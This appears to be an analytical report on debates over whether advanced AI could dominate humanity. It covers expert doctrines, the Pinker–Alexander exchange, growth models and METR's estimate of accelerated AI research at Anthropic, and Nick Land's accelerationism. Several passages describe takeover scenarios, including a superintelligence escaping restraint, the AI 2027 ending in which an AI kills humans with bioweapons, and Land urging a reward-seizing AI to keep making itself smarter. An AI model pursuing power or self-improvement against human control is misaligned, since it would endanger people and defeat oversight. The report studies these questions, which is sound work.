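A more modest version of the argument seems more convincing. If each increase in intelligence brings a smaller gain in power than the last, people might be able to defend themselves against a stronger AI system with slightly weaker ones that they control. They would still need to know that their own systems were loyal.

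### Three doctrines about advanced AI

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* sorts expert opinion partly by how much power experts expect AI to confer. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues presented the paper at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI. For each doctrine, they name one person who fits it fairly cleanly.

| Doctrine | What its supporters expect | Clear example |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Whoever first builds superintelligence keeps control of it and can overpower all rivals | Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher |
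| Extinction | People lose control of superintelligence, which probably kills them or permanently disempowers them | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Replacement | AI takes over much human work, but separate states, a recognizable economy and the human species survive | Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning |

Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect an AI lead to become a military one. Amadori and colleagues list the weapons these supporters expect, including missile defenses that undermine nuclear deterrence, cyberattacks that prevent retaliation, and huge coordinated swarms of drones. A country with all of these could disarm its rivals with little loss to itself. It might not remain a democracy, because anyone who secretly controlled its AI could carry out a sudden coup.

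Supporters of the dominance and extinction doctrines both think a superintelligence could outmaneuver any human effort to restrain it once it was out of control. Amadori and colleagues write that virtually all experts who consider superintelligence feasible in the near future share this view. The two camps disagree about whether its builders will learn to control it in time.

That claim is stronger than the paper's method allows. The paper collects and groups public statements, mostly from primary sources, but gives no rule for choosing experts or procedure for classifying their statements. It therefore shows that each doctrine exists, but not how common it is. The paper comes from staff at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and Conjecture, an AI company whose leaders also warn of extinction.

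The paper's categories overlap, as it acknowledges. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, appears under all three doctrines. The paper cites him on how an early lead could become lasting, quotes his 10–25% estimate of catastrophe, and describes his essay on AI's benefits as embodying the replacement doctrine. It cites Andreessen under replacement for his views on jobs, but doesn't discuss Verdon or Land. The paper therefore offers good evidence of a premise that risk advocates share with people who want their own side to win an AI race, but little evidence about accelerationists who expect competition never to end.

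The single-winner version has reached politics. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended that the government start a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first, and Donald Trump has used the slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites both and warns that such beliefs could be dangerous even if they are false. Governments cannot measure a rival's AI as easily as they can count its missiles, and a government that fears a disarming strike may attack first in a crisis.

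### Separating intelligence from power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the claim that intelligence leads to domination. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they define power as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that humans owe their power mainly to technology, since people had much the same brains long before they had engines or antibiotics. If power is separate from intelligence, people can withhold it from even a very intelligent system by limiting its permissions, monitoring it and keeping the means to stop it. The journalist Ezra Klein's October interview with Narayanan took its title, *Intelligence Isn't Power*, from this distinction (Klein, 2026).

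Their historical argument is only a partial refutation. Chimpanzees have had as much time as humans to develop advanced technology, so intelligence must explain part of why only humans did. But humans needed tens of thousands of years of shared learning to turn intelligence into control of the planet. A superintelligence would inherit most of that learning and could copy itself, which should make the process much faster. How much faster depends on several limits that thinking alone cannot remove.

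AlphaGo Zero played almost five million games in its three days of training, because a computer can simulate Go perfectly. Drugs and weapons must eventually be tested in the real world, which limits how much AI can speed up their development. Suppose a weapon takes ten years to develop, six of them spent building and testing prototypes. An AI that did all the other work instantly would cut the total to six years, making the project about 1.7 times as fast. A better designer would also need fewer prototypes, so this calculation understates what a superintelligence could achieve. AlphaFold, a DeepMind system, predicts protein shapes that once took months of laboratory work to determine, but it learned to do so from a large collection of shapes that scientists had spent decades measuring.

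An actor needs energy, materials and factories to carry out its plans. If it starts with a thousandth of the world's industrial capacity, it must double its share about ten times to control all of it. That would take ten years if each doubling takes a year, or ten months if each takes a month. Physical limits would therefore delay the actor, and the length of the delay depends on how fast machines can build more machines.

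The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that an economy depends on facts about particular times and places, and that no central planner can know them all. A shopkeeper, for example, knows which supplier is unreliable but may never have written it down. An AI with cameras, microphones and hundreds of millions of users could gather much of this local knowledge, but only where people give it access.

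**Chaos.** In a chaotic system, tiny errors in measurement grow until they ruin a forecast. As a simplified illustration, suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. If the error starts at E₀ and a forecast becomes useless when the error reaches T, it remains useful for this many days:

t = 2 × log₂(T/E₀)

Measurements 1,000 times better divide the initial error, E₀, by 1,000, or about 2¹⁰. If errors double every two days, that adds only ten doublings, or about 20 days, to the forecast. Measurements a million times better add about 40 days. In the real atmosphere the gain is smaller, because errors in the smallest features grow faster than errors in large ones, and greater intelligence cannot recover information that nobody measured.

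Chaos protects people less than this example may suggest. If a power-seeking AI can keep monitoring events and adjusting its plans, as a pilot does in turbulence, it does not have to predict the distant future. Its human opponents cannot predict events any further ahead than it can.

Opponents who fight back also impose limits. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures to attacks on nuclear forces could defeat even a superintelligence. Others they cite expect spies to erase any lead, and sceptics point out that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. These arguments are strongest against the prospect of a country disarming a nuclear rival. They are less reassuring about engineered diseases, because an attacker would need far less equipment.

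The programmer Maciej Cegłowski's Idle Words talk *Superintelligence* (2016), which shares its title with Bostrom's book, gives a comic example of greater intelligence and better weapons failing to guarantee an easy victory. In 1932 Australian soldiers with machine guns set out to cull emus that were damaging crops. The birds scattered, and the army gave up. But Australia made only a small effort, and humans have driven many other species extinct without trying.

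The weaker form of the premise holds despite these objections, since greater intelligence would bring large advantages in science, business and war. The stronger form also requires either an AI that improves too fast for anyone to respond or people who give it the resources it lacks.

### The exchange between Pinker and Alexander

A public quarrel in autumn 2026 centered on the connection between intelligence and domination. On September 20, Scott Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He agreed that AI poses dangers but called most extinction scenarios preposterous, starting with the paperclip maximizer.

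Pinker mainly argues that risk advocates treat intelligence as a quantity of power, on a scale running from animals through dull and clever people to an all-knowing machine. He thinks every intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied on October 6 that his case needs only the ordinary sense of "intelligent". In that sense, he argued, GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, a later model will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and there is no good reason to expect progress to stop just below the human level. He added that people who do well on one kind of cognitive test usually do well on others, and that researchers have found similar patterns in rats and across primate species. Newer AI models are likewise better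 than older ones at translation, sonnets and political forecasting all at once, often without specific training in each.

Alexander also brought up Pinker's record. In 2022 they had discussed why language models failed questions such as how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then one more. Alexander predicted larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker guessed they would not. GPT-4 could answer the question, and by October an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow.

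This is a strong reply to the claim that AI will not become generally more capable, and Pinker's failed predictions should lower confidence in his judgment about where progress will stop. But a machine could be better than people at every mental task and still have to wait for the results of an experiment. Alexander's evidence about correlated abilities supports the claim that superintelligence can exist more than the claim that it would be powerful.

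Pinker's other main argument, which he made earlier in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), is that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and that being smart is different from wanting something. He argued that people wrongly assume intelligence and a desire for status must go together because natural selection gave humans both. In a 2022 debate he mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination".

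Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* replied by citing instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI might try to control people because doing so helps it achieve some other goal, even if it doesn't enjoy dominating them. Pinker's premise resembles the orthogonality thesis, which risk advocates use to argue that a very intelligent AI might not be kind. If intelligence does not determine goals, it guarantees neither a desire for power nor concern for people. The question is then which goals training will produce, and whether an AI will pursue them beyond the task at hand.

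On November 23, Pinker (2026) continued the quarrel in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a much longer response that opens with an ending of *AI 2027*, which Alexander helped write. In that ending, a superintelligence covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. It then decides the remaining humans are in the way and kills them with biological weapons.

Robbins (2026) identifies a more practical disagreement in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire written in Rand's voice. Pinker sees AI's dependence on human-made chips and electricity as a safeguard against disaster. Alexander answers that people themselves will hand power to AI.

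The possibility that people hand control to AI may be the most important part of the exchange, because it does not require an AI to overcome every physical limit by cleverness. Amadori and colleagues describe how this could happen in war or business. Each side lets AI make more decisions because it fears that a less cautious competitor will, and eventually nobody can switch the systems off without losing. The competition that Verdon counts on for safety would then lead people to give up control. Pinker's safeguard lasts only while people still run the mines, chip factories and power stations, and companies such as Mechanize are working to automate human labor.

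## Could AI improve itself into an intelligence explosion?

A short lead over rivals is much more likely to be decisive if an intelligence explosion is possible. People argued about that possibility for half a century with almost no data. In 2026, METR measured how much AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic.

### How the idea developed

The British statistician I. J. Good published the argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wrote that this machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought someone would probably build one before the end of the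 twentieth century.

Good's argument gives a reason to expect better machines but does not establish how quickly they would arrive. Vinge (1993), in *The coming technological Singularity*, made speed central, predicting that superhuman minds would create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale" (reprinted on the website Afflictor). He compared the change to the arrival of humans, who can work out the results of an action without trying it, while animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows. He also described other routes to superhuman intelligence, including close links between people and computers and biological improvements to the brain. Vinge thought human competitiveness made the change inevitable, but he believed people could still influence how it began. Nick Land developed the claim of inevitability in a darker form.

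Ray Kurzweil saw the explosion as part of a much longer trend. According to his "law of accelerating returns", people use each generation of technology to build the next, so progress has been speeding up for centuries and needs no single machine to trigger it. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he charted decades of exponential growth in the computation a dollar buys and extended the curve to 2045. He welcomed this future because he expected people to merge with their machines and stop dying of old age.

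Yudkowsky also welcomed an intelligence explosion at first, though he later came to fear it. In 1996, as a teenager, he asked what would happen if computing speed doubles every two years and computers then start doing the research. The first doubling takes two years. Researchers who run twice as fast need one year for the second doubling, six months for the third and three months for the fourth, and the infinite series adds up to four years.

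In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument in explicit steps. He used "AI" for a machine as intelligent as people, "AI+" for a more intelligent one, and "AI++" for one as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. His premises were that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, unless a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it. The last step assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he called a proportionality thesis. If that is false, the gains can shrink until progress levels off. Suppose one machine is 10% better than people, its successor is 5% better than that, and the next gain is 2.5%. If the gains keep halving, the machines never get more than about 21% better than people.

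Yudkowsky then tried to make the argument empirical. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he wrote that the main issue was the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking ability is gained by using existing ability to improve minds. He looked for evidence in human evolution, chess programs and the history of computer chips. Human brains are three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains, for example, yet humans have far more than four times as much control over their surroundings. He asked both sides to write down their assumed returns as curves, so that historical data could rule some of them out.

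One of his main opponents was the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to improve through many small advances spread across many organizations, much as economies grow. The trading firm Jane Street hosted a debate between them in 2011, according to a sponsor's note in Patel's *Noam Brown* (2026), and planned another for October 2026 with a panel that included Kokotajlo and Erdil.

### A simple growth model

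The simplest model of the feedback is a differential equation:

dI/dt = kI^r

Here I is AI's capability, dI/dt is the speed at which it rises, k sets the initial pace, and r determines how strongly greater capability speeds up further progress. If I starts at 1, k is 0.5 and time is in years, three values of r give these solutions:

- For r = 0.5, I = (1 + t/4)²
- For r = 1, I = e^(t/2)
- For r = 1.5, I = 1/(1 − t/4)²

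| Year | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

In all three cases, AI gains more capability each year than the year before, but the doubling times differ. When r is 0.5, the first doubling takes 1.7 years and the second takes 2.3. When r is 1, every doubling takes 1.4 years. When r is 1.5, the first three doublings take about 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6 years, and they keep getting shorter until capability becomes infinite at the end of year four. Yudkowsky's 1996 series, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, corresponds to r = 2.

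No real machine can become infinitely capable. If the equation gives an infinite result, something it leaves out, such as a shortage of electricity, would limit growth first. The model therefore cannot predict how far an explosion would go, but it shows why the threshold at r = 1 matters so much.

The exponent combines two opposing effects. More capable AI does more and better research, so suppose research effort grows as I^a. Researchers also tend to make the easy discoveries first, so suppose the effort needed for each further 1% gain grows as I^b. The percentage growth rate is then proportional to I^(a−b), which gives:

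r = 1 + a − b

If doubling AI's capability doubles the research effort but triples the effort needed for the next 1% gain, r is about 0.4 and progress slows. If the effort needed rises by only half, r is about 1.4 and progress explodes. Bostrom described the same balance in *Superintelligence*, between "optimization power", the effort going into improvement, and "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving. The AI researcher François Chollet, a prominent critic of the idea of an intelligence explosion, expects diminishing returns to prevent one.

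People who agree about every experiment can still disagree about r if they use different units for I. If someone measures capability by the square of the original I, an r of 1.5 becomes 1.25. If they use a test on which nobody can score above 100%, an explosion will look like a slowdown as scores approach the maximum. One of the better units is effective compute. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the gain between two models as how many times as much computation developers would have needed to match the newer model using the older model's algorithms. If the newer model was trained with twice the computation, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same result, the gain is fourfold.

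There is also no reason for r to stay constant. It could be above 1 while AI is making improvements that human researchers had no time to try, then fall below 1 when those run out.

### Bottlenecks and Amdahl's law

A common objection is that AI can speed up only part of AI research. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl made a similar point about computers with many processors. If a fraction p of a job can go s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by this factor:

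speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI can speed up the work that takes 80% of research time, and the other 20% is spent waiting for experiments to finish. If AI does its part ten times as fast, research as a whole goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI does its part instantly, the waiting takes as long as before, so research can go at most five times as fast. In the growth model, such a ceiling, if permanent, would rule out ever-shorter doubling times. But it would still allow five years of progress in one year, which may be too fast for governments to keep up with.

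After Anthropic's code output increased eightfold, METR (2026) estimated in July what the increase implied for the company's researchers. If other tasks hold research back, AI must have sped up coding by a factor of at least 23. Researchers would be spending about a third as much time on coding as before, and their overall productivity would have risen by a factor of 2.75. If code can easily replace other work, researchers would be spending nearly twice as long on coding and producing about 4.2 times as much per hour. Code output alone is therefore a poor measure of how much research has sped up.

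Supporters of the explosion idea reply that the 20% is not fixed. A better researcher can choose more informative experiments, catch mistakes before an expensive run and predict the behavior of a large model from small ones. Better algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. If AI cuts the waiting from 20% of the original research time to 10%, the ceiling on the speedup rises from fivefold to tenfold. This is a good reason not to treat today's ceiling as permanent, but a ceiling remains because some experiments have to run at full scale. Nobody knows how few of those a superhuman researcher would need.

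Computation may not be the only bottleneck. In a September 2026 conversation with Dwarkesh Patel, three AI researchers discussed why an intelligence explosion might not happen by 2036. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said models may continue to lack judgment about research and engineering. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten suggested that further progress may require a new basic method that existing AI cannot invent. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, O'Neill distinguished optimizing a known target from deciding what the target should be. His example was the move from training AI on games to having it predict the next token in large amounts of text, which he considered a flash of human intuition. Even so, the three thought a tenfold increase in AI researchers' productivity within two years was credible.

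### What AI researchers expect

People who do AI research should know a good deal about its bottlenecks. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (March 2026). Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits.

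Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen said it would make other AI risks worse by speeding up everything at once, and seventeen worried that people and institutions would be unable to keep up.

Only two researchers clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, so the answers above do not mean that 20 researchers predicted an explosion. Eleven people mentioned limits on computation and five mentioned limits on data. Fifteen distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, because AI can already produce many ideas. One researcher at a frontier company said that human time would no longer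 limit progress once models could reliably judge their own answers.

Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work through gradual improvements. Academics were more likely to expect major obstacles, and one PhD student doubted that current language models could produce paradigm-shifting ideas. Senior staff at the companies encourage people to discuss self-improving AI, but one academic said that anyone who raised it at a university risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

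The split has several possible explanations, and the interviews cannot distinguish between them. Company researchers have watched from the inside as models improved, and have seen earlier objections fail. But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, and the companies need to impress investors.

Only about one in seven of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited took part. The researchers found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and eight through relevant workshops at two major machine-learning conferences. The other ten came through recommendations from earlier participants or contacts from an AI safety training program that also funded the study. These methods favored people already interested in the subject, although the interviewers also asked for names of people who would disagree. One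 author developed all the categories for the answers, and an AI model, Claude, sorted participants' positions on several questions. In the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies to keep their best research systems to themselves, but in the results section the figure is half of the 20 who gave a clear answer.

The study usefully catalogues reasons for and against an explosion, but it is poor evidence of how common each view is. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, just before the acceleration that METR later measured.

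### How much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic came out on November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on it with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computation, headcount and the use of AI.

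METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

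Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. It very tentatively estimated that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, but Anthropic's researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life" that it might do so soon.

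Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is particularly hard to check because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it disclosed that one team member had discussed a job there and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

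In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the less cautious private version, which put the central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

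Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the productivity of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Progress comes from both more computation and better algorithms. If each had supplied half of the earlier progress and growth in computation did not speed up, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
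2. Better algorithms require both researchers' labor and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery varies with the square root of labor. Discovering improvements two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times as much labor.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. After months of acceleration, the labor needed to keep up the new pace has probably risen to about ten times the old amount.

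Cotra compares this to giving every researcher at Anthropic ten days of working time for each day that passes outside. She stresses that the real number could be much higher or lower. Her tenfold figure is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report informally, but there is good reason to distrust such reports. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's researchers had claimed a twofold gain from one model in February and a fourfold gain from its successor, Mythos Preview. He doubted the gains were that large, because an earlier METR experiment found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

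METR's result is still important evidence, because it relies on more than staff opinions and was larger than well-informed people expected. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz. The weaker form of the premise, that AI speeds up AI research, now has strong support.

### The debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo

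Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about the strong form when Patel brought them together on November 27. They discussed the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Patel put Erdil's estimate at around 20% and Kokotajlo's at more than 50%. In the conversation itself, Erdil gave a range of 10–20% for the next three years.

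Erdil traced most of the difference to the idea of a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, the supply of chips is fixed and the supply of real-world data is roughly fixed. AI finds ways to use both more efficiently, and the improved AI then finds more. An explosion requires this feedback to continue through many tenfold gains, perhaps fitting ten years of progress into six months. Erdil doesn't deny that the feedback exists, but he thinks the evidence that it would continue that far is too thin to justify high confidence.

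Kokotajlo thinks AI will probably automate the entire research process in 2027, and that progress will then speed up greatly. He expects the faster research to remove many of AI's present weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do to learn something. Paul Christiano, who has led alignment research at OpenAI, is similarly worried. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down.

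The participants agreed that the gap between their estimates was not enormous. Even a 20% chance of superintelligence before 2029 would be a reason for governments to prepare now. In practice, they differ more in how they would interpret the next year of data. If progress at Anthropic stayed at twice its old pace, that would largely fit Erdil's view, but Kokotajlo would have to explain why the explosion had not begun.

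### What the evidence can show about r

A doubled pace of progress seems at first to imply that r is above 1. In the growth model, the percentage growth rate is proportional to I^(r−1). If AI's effective compute rose tenfold while the growth rate doubled, r would be about 1.3. Replacing the doubling with METR's lower and upper figures of 1.3 and 3 would give r values of about 1.1 and 1.5, so all three values are in the explosive range.

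However, the calculation assumes that AI was driving its own improvement throughout, when people did nearly all the research at Anthropic until recently. Any large new source of labor would have sped up progress once. If AI adds the equivalent of several times the existing staff, progress speeds up even when r is below 1, then slows as discoveries become harder. The acceleration since October 2025 could be the start of an explosion or a one-time increase in pace.

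One year of data is also too little to distinguish the two cases. In the worked example, capability after a year was 1.6 with an r of 0.5 and 1.8 with an r of 1.5. That difference of about 14% is much smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate. The gap is more than fivefold by the third year, but an explosion would be well under way by then, so decisive evidence about r may come too late to use.

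Interviews and forecasts are even less direct evidence about r. Researchers can identify obstacles that would lower r, but they can't observe how a much more capable AI would deal with them. Erdil's 20% and Kokotajlo's 50% are partly judgments about r, and neither has a measurement that would force the other to agree.

Tracking the growth rate while accounting for chips, staff and spending would give better evidence. If the rate keeps rising while those inputs grow no faster than before, r is probably above 1, at least for now. If it settles at a higher level, r may be close to 1 or a bottleneck may have taken hold. A decline would suggest diminishing returns. Anthropic already has some of the necessary data. The material it removed from METR's report included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which are among the information outsiders would most need to estimate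 r.

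## How do Nick Land and effective accelerationism describe the runaway process?

METR looked for runaway improvement inside one AI company. Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, believed that capitalism as a whole had been a runaway process for centuries and that AI was its latest stage. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) kept his idea of a self-amplifying economy, based it on thermodynamics and turned it into a movement.

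### Land's theory of capital

Nick Land's *Meltdown* (1994) mixes philosophy with cyberpunk fiction and rarely defines its terms or argues for its claims. In Land's account, ocean trade and more calculating ways of doing business began to reinforce each other around the Renaissance. Profits paid for machines, machines brought more profits, and eventually markets began to "manufacture intelligence". In his view, nobody designed this process, and it serves no human purpose.

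Land says the runaway process is heading for a *technocapital singularity*. Epoch Magazine explains this as the point where markets, machines and intelligence become so tightly joined that capitalism works like an independent, inhuman circuit. Land writes "technocapital" as one word because he sees little difference between technology and capital. In Urbanomic's *Teleoplexy* (2014), he borrows from the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who thought productive methods tend to be roundabout. Someone who catches fish by hand can spend a week making a net, eat less that week and catch more fish afterwards. The net is both savings and technology. Land defines *acceleration* as the "time-structure of capital accumulation", in which societies keep diverting resources from consumption into better means of production.

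A *runaway* process is unchecked positive feedback, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound gets louder until the equipment reaches its limit. Land wrote in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (carried by the blog Obsolete Capitalism, 2017) that capital is nothing but this tendency to accelerate. He calls the purpose that such a process seems to have *teleoplexy*. Land thinks capital has a direction that nobody chose, much as biologists say that eyes are "for" seeing although nobody designed them.

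Land gives people a small and temporary part in this process. *Meltdown* describes man as "a problem, drag", and its best-known line is "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." Land calls the institutions that try to keep people in charge the *Human Security System*, and he expects them to fail.

Land also hinted at a date for the singularity. *Meltdown* lists the years 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011 as thresholds. The gaps between them are 256, 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years, so if they keep halving, the series ends in 2012. Yudkowsky's 1996 series, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, has the same mathematical form. No singularity arrived in 2012, though the neural network AlexNet set off the deep-learning boom that year. Land was right to favor neural networks over hand-coded expert systems, which he called "caged". But he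 gave no reason why the gaps should halve, so the dates are closer to numerology than to a forecast.

### How Land differs from AI risk advocates

In the standard intelligence explosion, which Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2008 under the name "foom", AI systems improve themselves. METR can look for evidence of this by comparing Anthropic's progress before and after a certain month. For Land, the whole loop of investment, industry and computing improves itself, and an AI laboratory is only one part of it. His theory therefore doesn't require a machine to cross some threshold, but it is much harder to test because he names no measurement that would show the loop had stopped improving itself.

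The two accounts also disagree about whether people can steer the process. Yudkowsky wants governments to step in while they can, but Land thinks people have already run out of time. He wrote that accelerationism predicts "you'll be too slow to deal with it coherently". The history of nuclear power partly supports both views. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, so a country can turn away from a powerful technology, but France and China kept theirs. Land is right only if someone always keeps going when others stop. According to the journalist Matthew d'Ancona, Land also complained that universities, the media and officials were obstructing "acceleration into techno-commercial Singularity", a complaint that makes sense only if obstruction can work.

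Land's most developed disagreement with AI risk advocates is over goals. They hold the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Land accepts Omohundro's list of intermediate goals but denies that there is anything else to want. Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, quotes the central claim of Land's post "Against Orthogonality": "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is a means to something else. Parents' love for their children, for example, began as a means of passing on genes.

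Pollack finds this plausible but replies that Land cannot know there are no purposes outside nature. Even if there are none, the claim weakens Land's argument, because if love began as a means and people now value it for itself, evolution has already produced minds that want more than survival and intelligence. Training could also produce an AI that wants more than these.

Land has a better argument based on competition. Suppose one AI uses all its gains to become more capable and grows by 10% a year, while another uses a tenth of its gains to make paperclips and grows by 9%. After a century, the first is about 2.5 times the size of the second. However, a clever paperclip maximizer would foresee this and put off making paperclips until it had no rivals. It would then grow as fast as the first AI and could win the competition with its original goal intact.

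In a later post, "Will-to-Think", Land argued that a mind should be willing to give up its goals. AI risk advocates often point out that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die. Land imagined a pill that would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he could not foresee. Land thought that refusing it meant trusting something more than intelligence, and that nobody could defend that choice without relying on thought. But Gandhi could use his intelligence to protect what he values, by taking a smaller dose or first studying what the pill did to other people. The philosopher Reza Negarestani is harsher in Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), where he says Land's view "immunizes itself against reasons".

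Land also welcomes the outcome Yudkowsky dreads. He once discussed a scenario in which an AI takes over the Earth to protect the button that delivers its reward. He advised the AI to forget the button and keep making itself smarter. Pollack, by contrast, sides with humans ("with the monkeys").

*The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a study of Land's idea of capital, grants that he traces real tendencies in capitalism, but it finds contradictions in his account of capital breaking away from people and contrasts his vision of a singularity with the climate crisis. A simpler reason to doubt his account is that prices still depend on what buyers want, and the buyers are still people or organizations that people run. Land would need to show how an economy could keep growing after losing its human customers.

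### The founding argument of e/acc

Verdon and a collaborator known online as Bayeslord wrote *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* in 2022, just before Verdon started his chip company. The notes rely on two ideas from physics. *Free energy* is energy that can do useful work, and *entropy* is, roughly, a measure of how far energy has spread into forms that cannot. The argument has six steps:

1. Physics favors matter that captures free energy and converts it to entropy.
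2. Life is matter of this kind. It makes copies of itself because more copies use up free energy faster.
3. Intelligence is a quicker form of the same adaptation, because an animal that recognizes patterns can find resources without waiting for evolution.
4. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" made up of many agents. Markets move resources to the most useful ones, so capitalism is a form of intelligence.
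5. Central control damages this intelligence. Regulators rely on simple models of a chaotic system, and a few corrupt people at the top can ruin the whole structure.
6. People should therefore speed the process toward its limit, the technocapital singularity.

Land appears only in a footnote, which credits him with the view of capitalism as a form of intelligence. The physics comes from elsewhere.

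### What the physics supports

Jeremy England, a physicist then at MIT, developed the theory behind the first step. He started from a result that Gavin Crooks proved in the late 1990s, building on work by Christopher Jarzynski. It compares the probability of a sequence of events with the probability of the same sequence in reverse:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(S/k)

S is the total entropy that the forward sequence produces, and k is Boltzmann's constant. If S is 10k, the forward sequence is about 22,000 times as likely as the reverse, so processes that give off a lot of heat rarely reverse.

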